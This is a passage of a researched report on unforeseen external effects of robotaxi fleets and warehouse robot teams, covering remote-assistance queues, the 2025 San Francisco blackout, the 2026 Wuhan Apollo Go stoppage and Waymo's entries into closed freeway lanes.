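# Unforeseen external effects of autonomous vehicle fleets and warehouse robot teams

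## The fleets in service and what counts as an external effect

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. A warehouse robot moves stock around a storage building so that workers don't have to walk to fetch it. Companies run both in large groups called fleets. The machines in a fleet usually have the same software, maps and support staff, and they share streets or floors with each other and with people. Fleets can therefore cause some kinds of harm that one machine alone could not. For example, fifteen cars that stop on one avenue for the same good reason can hold up an ambulance, while a single stopped car would be only a small nuisance.

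An external effect is a consequence for people, other traffic or the surroundings that is not part of the machines' task. A robotaxi's task is to take a passenger from one address to another. Beeping under someone's bedroom window at three in the morning is an external effect, and so is the distance the car drives empty to its next passenger. Researchers call such an effect a negative side effect when it is harmful and the machine's model of the world, or the score it is built to optimize, leaves the harm out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a single self-driving car that was carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians but drives fast through a puddle and soaks them.

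### Robotaxi fleets

A driverless car's computer combines signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors, predicts where nearby people and vehicles are about to go, and sets steering and speed many times a second. When the situation is ambiguous, the software can send a question to remote assistance staff in an operations centre, who answer it but do not steer the car.

*Fleet response* (2024), from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the traffic cones are oddly arranged. The car's software sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the sensors detect, rewinds the footage if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path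 for it. The software evaluates the answer and may reject it. Sometimes it still stops the car, which then either sets off again by itself or waits for a roadside crew to retrieve it. A stoppage is an unplanned halt in a place where the car obstructs others.

The agents do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio works as long as cars seldom need help and need it at different times, which was not the case in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo also gives the median one-way delay of the connection, 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, but these figures exclude the time a car waits for a free agent. Senator Ed Markey asked several companies for that waiting time too. Aurora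 (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure in its reply, and the shuttle and robotaxi company May Mobility gave only the delay of its link. Aurora did say that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but on a narrow city street a vehicle may have nowhere to pull off.

People disagree about whether Waymo's remote agents are drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, holds that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators (Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving. Some of its American staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but by the company's account in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi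 operations* (2026), they have done so only in training. About half the agents work in the Philippines, and Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The dispute matters for licences and liability, but for a blocked street, the number of agents and the fact that they can mostly only advise matter more.

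A third part of the system, the dispatcher, is software that manages the whole fleet. It matches ride requests to cars, sends idle cars towards predicted demand, and calls them in to charge. It has to balance the number of cars in each district. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis of Baidu's robotaxi business, points out that with too few cars, passengers wait and each car travels far to reach them, while with too many, the cars split the same orders and drive around empty more. When robotaxis line a street, the dispatcher has usually sent them to the neighbourhood and each car's own software has picked the kerb.

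Waymo's fleet has grown quickly, and the best public counts come from its recalls. A recall for a software fault is a formal notice to the regulator, usually followed by an update that the company sends to the cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 driving systems in May 2025. A June 2026 letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) put the number at 3,871, counting only fifth-generation systems. Two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These are counts of equipment, so the number of cars on the road on a given day is lower. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also reportedly wanted 8,000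 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), far more than the November count.

Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but its cars are spread very unevenly among them. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports figures Bloomberg gathered in September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Los Angeles had roughly seven cars per square mile of service area, San Francisco fewer than four, and Phoenix between one and two. Density is a better guide than the national total to effects that need several cars in one place.

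Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is harder to count. It had reached 30 cities by October 2026, but Huxiu notes that service is at very different stages among them, and some have only tests. In London the cars are still on trial, while in Dubai they carry paying passengers with no driver and Baidu has doubled the fleet. These details come from 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a summary of Baidu's quarterly results, which also gives the distance driven from July to September as about 34 million kilometres. At its weekly rate in February 2026, Waymo would drive more than 80 million kilometres a quarter, so Apollo Go drives well under half as much. The digest attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the fleet in Wuhan, long Apollo Go's main market, at over 1,000 vehicles in late 2024. That figure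 is out of date, because Baidu suspended commercial service throughout Wuhan after many cars stalled there on 31 March 2026. In November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a gradual return.

### Warehouse robot teams

In a traditional warehouse, a worker walks the aisles with a trolley and picks goods off the shelves. Robots instead bring the goods to the worker.

Some warehouse robots bring shelves to the workers. A flat, wheeled robot drives under a free-standing shelf, lifts it and carries it to a workstation at the edge of the floor. The worker takes out the item shown on a screen, and the robot takes the shelf away. Amazon has used such robots for more than a decade. On a company page about workplace safety, Amazon says they shorten walking distances and reduce bending and twisting. Amazon's newer Sequoia system delivers containers to a workstation designed to let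 people do more of the work between mid-thigh and mid-chest height. The same page lists more than 750,000 mobile robots, but its latest injury data are from 2022. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025.

The other way is to do without aisles. Ocado, a British company that began as an online grocer and now also sells its warehouse technology, stacks plastic bins in a dense block and lays a grid of rails over the top. Robots the size of a small washing machine run along the rails. Each one stops above a stack, lowers a gripper and pulls up the top bin. If the bin it needs is deeper, robots first have to move the bins above it. A large site runs a thousand or more robots on one grid, passing close to each other at speed. No one walks on the grid in normal operation, and a robot that breaks down in the middle is awkward to reach.

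In both designs, central software assigns each robot its tasks, such as bringing a shelf to station 12, and plans its route. It also keeps the robots apart, typically by reserving squares of the floor so that no two robots hold the same square at once. Reservations prevent collisions but can cause a deadlock, in which each robot waits for another to move and none can. For example, four robots around a small block are deadlocked if each is waiting for the square that the next one occupies.

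In a warehouse, one program with access to every robot's position largely chooses the robots' joint action, meaning everything they do at the same time. The operator could in principle check a plan for harmful combinations of actions before any robot moves. A robotaxi company also has its own cars' positions, but each car chooses its own manoeuvres, and no central plan directs the pedestrians, buses and fire engines around it. Harms from combined actions should therefore be easier to prevent in warehouses, at least those that the designers thought to look for.

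### Policy, reward, training and simulation

Four terms from machine learning recur in this subject. A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores the results of those actions, for example higher for a quick trip and much lower for a collision. Training means adjusting a policy, on recorded data or by trial and error, until it does better by such a measure. Simulation means running the policy in a computer model of the street or warehouse, where mistakes do no real damage. Baidu, for example, trains its robotaxis with Apollo World, an AI model of the road environment (Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026)).

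Harm can go unnoticed at any of these points. If the reward counts travel time but has no penalty for splashing pedestrians, the best policy under that reward is to drive fast through the puddle. A simulator may not reveal the problem, because people build simulators too and, as Saisubramanian and colleagues observe, the model never quite matches the actual environment. They add that side effects are typically hardest to spot at the design stage when they don't stop the machine from finishing its task. Most effects of fleets are of this type, since the passenger still arrives and the parcel still ships.

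### Combined, cumulative and common-cause effects

A combined effect appears only when several machines act together. Suppose three robots stop side by side in a corridor and block a worker with a burnt hand from reaching the first-aid room. Any one of the robots alone would have left room to pass.

A cumulative effect grows with the number of machines, each adding a little. Suppose a depot sends 200 cars down a residential street every night. One car is barely audible indoors, but the residents hear one every two minutes and sleep badly.

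A common-cause error is the same mistake made by many machines because they share software, maps or a network. For example, if a map update marked fire station driveways as waiting areas, cars all over the city would park across them, even though no car influenced another.

We can tell these apart by asking what would happen without the other machines. If two of the three robots were removed, the corridor would be open, so the harm was combined. If half the cars were removed, the street would be about half as noisy. If only one robotaxi remained in the city with the faulty map, it would still block its fire station. Similarly, if a lone robotaxi misjudges a cyclist's speed and hits the cyclist, the rest of the fleet made no difference. The crash may be serious, and it may be an external effect of that one car, but it is not evidence of a joint effect unless other machines helped cause it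 or the same fault appears across the fleet.

Common-cause errors are included, even though the machines do not interact, because the errors can happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each stall on one day in a thousand, independently of each other. The city sees one stall a day on average, and ten or more on about one day in nine million. If instead a shared fault stalls all 1,000 cars on the same day, once in a thousand days, the average is still one stall a day, and a safety record that reports only averages would look the same. But tow trucks, police officers and remote assistance staff can handle one stalled car every day and still be unable to handle a thousand at once. The stalled cars then do affect each other, because they wait in the same queue for help and block the roads that the tow trucks need. A common-cause error can therefore set off a combined effect, and a single incident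 may belong under both headings.

### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these effects. Incident reports by journalists, police and companies establish that something can happen and often how, but they leave out uneventful operation and so give no rate. Official counts come closer to a rate, provided that operators and city agencies record the same events in the same way. Injury statistics cover many workers over several years, but a warehouse that brings in robots tends to change its quotas and mix of goods as well, which makes the robots' own effect hard to isolate. In road experiments, researchers decide which cars drive automatically and can attribute the change in traffic to them, though they use few cars and artificial conditions. Simulations can fill a whole city with robotaxis that do not yet exist, but their results are only as good as the assumptions about how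 people will travel and drive. Formal models describe the machines and the harm in mathematics and specify exactly when safe individual behaviour adds up to joint harm, though mostly in toy problems far smaller than any real fleet. Records of how companies train and test their machines can help explain why an effect was not prevented, but much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

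## Incident reports: fleets that stopped in traffic

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E power substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, main streets jammed, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Waymo's robotaxis handled the conditions for several hours, but early in the evening many of them stopped and waited at intersections and in traffic lanes. The incident is better documented than most robotaxi fleet stoppages because the state regulator pressed Waymo for figures and the city held a hearing.

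### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do. Each car halts, then crosses in turn. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote assistance staff before crossing, and it stays stopped until someone answers. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

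Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services in the state. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling cars back to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and the staff fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to park or return. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

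Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo's managers explained the delay at a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. They said that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and that Waymo did not cancel trips already under way because its protocol was to bring riders to their destinations. That protocol suits individual passengers, but it also kept hundreds of cars on streets where each might soon need help.

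The most serious consequences were for the emergency services. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) gives a slightly different split. A Waymo spokesperson said the company's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved another two. At the hearing, the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, seemed to suggest that her colleagues had moved far more than two, and complained that they were becoming "default roadside assistance". Neither Waymo nor the city has published a list of cars and locations that would settle the number.

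City dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through at once when he called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The hotline and the remote assistance service failed in the same way at the same time because both had only enough staff for an ordinary day.

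It is unknown how much of the evening's gridlock the robotaxis caused. Waymo mainly blames the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, which is plausible because human drivers were stuck too and the city's light rail had to cut service. The delays to the ambulance and fire crews are stronger evidence that robotaxis caused disruption than the general congestion is, because the city attributes those delays to particular Waymo cars.

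### What the figure of 1,500 counts

SFCTA writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but this figure counts stoppages, not vehicles. Press reports at the time put Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at about 800. Both numbers are roughly right.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm, and together they logged 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, such as remote assistance. The average was 1.9 events per car, which means many cars must have stopped more than once. At most 829 different cars stalled, and probably fewer, but Waymo has not given the number.

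More than 96 per cent of the events ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest ended with a manual retrieval, though according to the filing some of these cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo argues that the total is a poor measure of its effect on traffic. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. A car might have been waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge. Waymo adds in a footnote that, without an expert's review of each event, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

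These objections to the count are fair, but it also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes. Since each of the 1,593 events lasted at least two minutes, together they come to at least 53 hours of standing still within an eleven-hour period. The true figure could be several times higher. The amount of that time spent in a live traffic lane matters most for an ambulance.

Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed that day, which shows that the basic rule worked. But a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before driving on would presumably still be counted as having crossed successfully. If every stoppage had occurred at a dark signal, there would have been more than one stoppage for every five crossings. Some had other causes, so the real proportion was lower.

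At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a blackout timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company released a timeline and the number of stoppage events, but not the number of stalled cars, and reserved the right to keep its regular quarterly stoppage data confidential.

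### When requests outrun the staff

Some invented numbers help explain why the cars managed for five hours and then failed within one. Suppose that in a blackout each moving car sends 0.06 requests a minute, or one about every 17 minutes, and that the staff can answer 40 a minute.

A fleet of 400 cars sends 24 requests a minute, and no lasting queue forms. A fleet of 800 sends 48, eight more than the staff can answer, so at first the queue grows by eight cars a minute. But a waiting car sends no further requests, so the flow of new ones falls as the queue grows. The queue settles at 133 cars, when the other 667 send 0.06 × 667 = 40 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. It reaches half that length in about twelve minutes. Once the queue settles, each car waits 133 ÷ 40 minutes, or about three minutes and twenty seconds, long enough to count as a stoppage event under the CPUC's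 definition.

The critical fleet size in this example is 667 cars. Each car beyond that adds one to the queue, so with 1,000 cars, 333 are waiting at any moment, each for more than eight minutes. The cars in the fleet of 800 run the same software as those in the fleet of 400 and send the same questions equally often. A test of one car, or of a small fleet, would show a cautious vehicle that gets a prompt answer. The queue is a combined effect in the sense of the previous section, because removing half the cars would eliminate the queue, not just halve it.

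A fleet can also cross the threshold without growing. If a wider blackout or more chaotic traffic makes each car request confirmation twice as often, 400 cars will overload the same staff. Something like this must have happened at 5 pm on 20 December, since Waymo did not add cars that afternoon. The fleet's growth over the preceding years had used up the staff's spare capacity, and the long outage then pushed requests past what they could handle. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that it is now refining the confirmation checks to match its current scale.

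The example probably understates the wait in two ways. Waiting cars block other robotaxis, which may then face confusing situations and add their own requests to the queue. Waymo's remote staff also serve all its cities at once, so a blackout in San Francisco could make a car in Phoenix wait longer for help. But the example overstates the wait by treating every request as equally slow to answer. In a real emergency, staff who have just seen one dark intersection can probably confirm the next one faster.

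Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this calculation. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, which is the 0.06 in the example. Waymo has published its number of agents, but that figure is of limited use without knowing how often they help.

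Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The arithmetic partly supports this. Each car behaved as its designers intended, but there were too few support staff for the number of cars behaving that way. However, the software determines how often cars send requests, so changing it is one way to shorten the queue. In the example, if cars had sent a request every 21 minutes instead of every 17, all 800 would have kept moving with no extra staff.

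### Waymo's fixes and the March hearing

Most of Waymo's changes are of this kind. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at a dark signal and reduces the number of requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so managers can act sooner. Either change would probably have helped on 20 December. The alert is arguably the more general remedy, because a surge in requests can be detected whatever its cause, but this one covers only requests about signals.

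At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's managers apologized and told the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, that they had also given the hotline's dispatchers more training, set up a triage system for urgent problems and improved staffing for major incidents. The possibility of paying workers from firms such as the delivery company DoorDash to help with stalled cars also came up during questioning.

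Supervisors did not get most of the numbers they wanted. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Its refusal to give the ratio is odd, because it had published its worldwide ratio two weeks earlier. KQED reports that a manager also could not say how many additional staff had been hired for surges.

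Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines to judge conditions in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management replied that the agents' location had played no part in the failure. On that point the company seems to be right, because the longer connection adds about a tenth of a second, while the waits were at least two minutes. Waymo also said that it forecasts demand for assistance and can raise the supply of agents to match. That is harder to accept, since the supply did not rise enough on the evening of the failure.

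The relevant law at the hearing was AB 1777, a 2024 California law on how driverless cars must deal with first responders. From 1 July 2026, it requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The 53 minutes on hold were more than a hundred times that limit. The law also provides for emergency geofencing, which lets first responders mark out an area that operators must keep their cars away from. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but its representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

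These rules work well for a fire on one block but less well in a blackout over a third of the city, because firefighters cannot geofence every street they may need, and a car that is already stuck cannot leave when ordered to. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of the fire department, told the supervisors that even when firefighters reach a remote operator by phone, the operator sometimes cannot move the car. Someone then has to get in and drive it.

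### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Four weeks after the hearing, Baidu's Apollo Go fleet stopped on the main roads of Wuhan. According to Caixin Global, police received the first reports at 8:57 pm. In a video reported by Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), puts the number at 80 to 100 and places the cars on the second and third ring roads and other main roads.

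Police reported no injuries, but there were collisions. 凤凰网 reports several crashes in which following drivers could not stop in time, and CarExpert, citing another trade publication, reports at least three road accidents.

Passengers' accounts differ mostly in how long it took to reach a human. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes the account of Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu could open the doors but did not dare to get out into the passing traffic. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

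Another rider fared better, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No help had come after ten minutes, although the screen had said five, but an agent answered the emergency button within seconds and told the rider to leave the car. A third rider, quoted in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Such uneven responses are typical of an overloaded phone line, which would mean that riders in the Wuhan stoppage, too, ended up in a queue for human help.

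Police said the suspected cause was a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The July article in 凤凰网 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk" routine, which stopped them where they were. Analysts cited by TechNode also considered a weakness in the algorithms as a possible cause.

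On 2 April an official of Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish the results of its investigation. Five months later FintecDaily was still quoting the police's preliminary wording, and noted that Apollo Go had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed. The lost connection is therefore the best available explanation but not an established one. It also doesn't explain why only about 100 cars were reported stalled, when Apollo Go had over 1,000 in Wuhan by late 2024. If all of them depended on the same link, then either many were off the road that evening, the fault affected only part of the system, or the count is far too low.

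The outage also affected companies other than Baidu. In late April China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start pilot projects or enter new cities. Bloomberg reported this from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm it at the time (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). According to The Edge Singapore, regulators had paused permits at least once before because of an incident involving Baidu. The freeze had ended by 23 July, when San Vicente (2026) published *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Permits returned only in some cities at first. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* lists Momenta among the first recipients, for trials in Shenzhen.

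The cars stayed away longer in Wuhan itself. 王 (2026) reports in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that in June a resident found rows of them under sunshades in a remote car park. The app still listed the city as open, but it showed no free cars when anyone ordered a ride. Some drivers told 王 that traffic was smoother without the robotaxis. Many riders wanted them back, mainly because they were cheap and clean and had no driver who could refuse a fare.

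Riders on social media first reported a restart at the beginning of August. They said they could call cars in three outlying districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily collected their experiences. People in the development zone completed trips, while in Caidian the app accepted orders but then found no car for a long time. Yet in November the local authorities still spoke only of road tests in the development zone, although Huxiu mentions that some areas had resumed service by then. Perhaps the August rides were part of a trial.

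On 18 August Apollo Go added a notice to its app that lists network failures, power cuts and hacking among the known risks. Users accept these risks when they order a ride. The notice may affect Baidu's liability towards its passengers, but the people who ran into the back of a stalled car were not passengers and had not accepted the risks.

### Drained batteries, and Cruise's earlier stoppages

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco gridlock as people left the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Crews had to tow several that ran out of charge. One resident sat in traffic for two hours, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty Waymos. These details come from *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), which relies on a report by the television station NBC Bay Area.

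A robotaxi uses electricity even when stationary, to run its computers and sensors and to heat or cool the cabin. It cannot reach a charger in a jam, and if its battery runs out, it keeps blocking the road after the jam has cleared. The crowd caused the original gridlock, and Popa's article includes neither the number of cars towed nor a measure of how much they prolonged the delay. The article is much weaker evidence than the blackout filing, but it does show a fleet failing while its software and connection were apparently intact.

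Smaller versions of the Wuhan stoppage happened in San Francisco nearly four years earlier. At least four times in the spring and early summer of 2022, cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary with a competing service in the city, lost contact with the company's servers and could not move for substantial periods. On 28 June, Cruise lost contact with nearly 60 cars, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district on the night of a large music festival, and Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network.

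### Three causes and their remedies

Overloaded staff, a lost connection and empty batteries all leave a row of stopped cars, but fleet size matters differently in each case. Staff become overloaded only above a certain fleet size, so a smaller fleet would have avoided the problem. A lost connection is a common-cause failure that stops each car regardless of fleet size, so twice as many cars means twice as many obstacles, at least until they need more tow trucks and phone agents than are available. Batteries drain one by one over hours, which in principle gives the dispatcher time to withdraw cars before a predictable event such as a fireworks show.

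The remedies differ too. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but could do little for a car in Wuhan that they could not contact. Waymo's blackout marker also needs a working network connection to reach its cars. The remedy for Wuhan is a car that can get out of the way unaided. China's draft mandatory standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, takes a similar approach. As 王 summarizes it, a car may receive remote assistance but must not depend on it for driving, and its own system must bring it to a safe state when communication fails.

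A bill to revise the road traffic law followed in August. It would make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations committed under automated driving unless they can show that the system was not involved. *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, presents the bill as a result of the Wuhan stoppage. FintecDaily treats it as part of a series of policies going back to 2020. That account is more convincing because the bill appeared within five months of the stoppage, which is a short time to prepare a revision of a national law.

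### Is stopping the safe choice?

Companies and their supporters defend these stoppages by arguing that a car in doubt should stop. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily called the Wuhan halt a deliberate safety strategy and compared it with Waymo's behaviour in the San Francisco blackout. The comparison is loose, because Waymo's cars had not lost their connection and were waiting for an answer to a question, but the principle is the same. A stationary car hits nobody, and if only one car stops, it delays the people behind it by a few minutes.

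For a single car, the argument depends on where it stops. A car standing in a live lane of an elevated ring road at night is itself a hazard, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan show. Zhu thinks the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. American companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically do this when they cannot reach remote staff in time. The office objected in its report that this assumes the car can find its way to the roadside without the guidance it has just failed to get.

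The argument for stopping has a further gap when many cars stop at once. Each stop may prevent a collision for that car, but together the stopped cars fill roads that ambulances, tow trucks and other robotaxis need, and they lengthen each other's wait for help. A rule that weighs one car's crash risk against that car's delay leaves out these effects, so it will make cars stop too often when conditions are uncertain for the whole fleet at the same moment. TechNode's analysts thought Baidu's "safe stop" may not have accounted for how a large-scale failure would affect public traffic.

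Waymo's remedy is to have its cars cross dark intersections more decisively, but the evidence that this is safe is limited. The company told KQED that its cars had crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident. That record is still statistically compatible with a true crash rate of up to about one in 2,300 crossings, which would mean three crashes in the next blackout of that size. Remote staff had also checked some of the 7,000 crossings, and Waymo is cutting back those checks. The change may well be worthwhile, given that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

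Pulling over is better where there is room, and a car can do it without making a risky crossing or waiting for staff to reply. However, kerb space that is enough for ten cars may not be enough for 800.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a fleet mishandles a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. A strong earthquake could knock out traffic lights, the mobile network and power to the depots on the same day, when ambulances need clear streets. In its filing to the CPUC, Waymo instead argues that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its current rulemaking.

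## Incident reports: many vehicles making the same mistake or choice

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars made the same mistake in the same place, driving into a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that crews had closed for construction. The cars had not stalled or lost their connection. They hit nobody, but workers there had good reason to expect no traffic. Six days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

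### Closed freeway lanes

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, imposed the ban. It covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after similar ones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

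The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. The incident is weaker evidence of a fleet problem than the three cars near Burlingame because it involved only one robotaxi, although other cars with the same software might well have done the same.

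Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo filed a recall on 19 November. According to Rivers's summary, the recall documents list eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including the three near Burlingame, and three more on 9 November.

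The entries of 9 November are the most worrying. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy and had only kept the cars off freeways. It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

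Waymo's own account of the spring makes it hard to accept a company spokesperson's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

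Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May entries. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Moving into an empty lane is often the safest way to avoid a hazard in ordinary traffic, but in a construction zone the lane without traffic is where people are working. The company stopped freeway driving again, updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By the autumn, its cars were entering closed lanes again.

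Twelve of the 13 entries Waymo listed for the spring fell on two days. Unrelated errors would have been spread over many more days. Most likely, the software misread the signs or cones at a few closures, and every car routed that way was at risk of making the same mistake until someone intervened.

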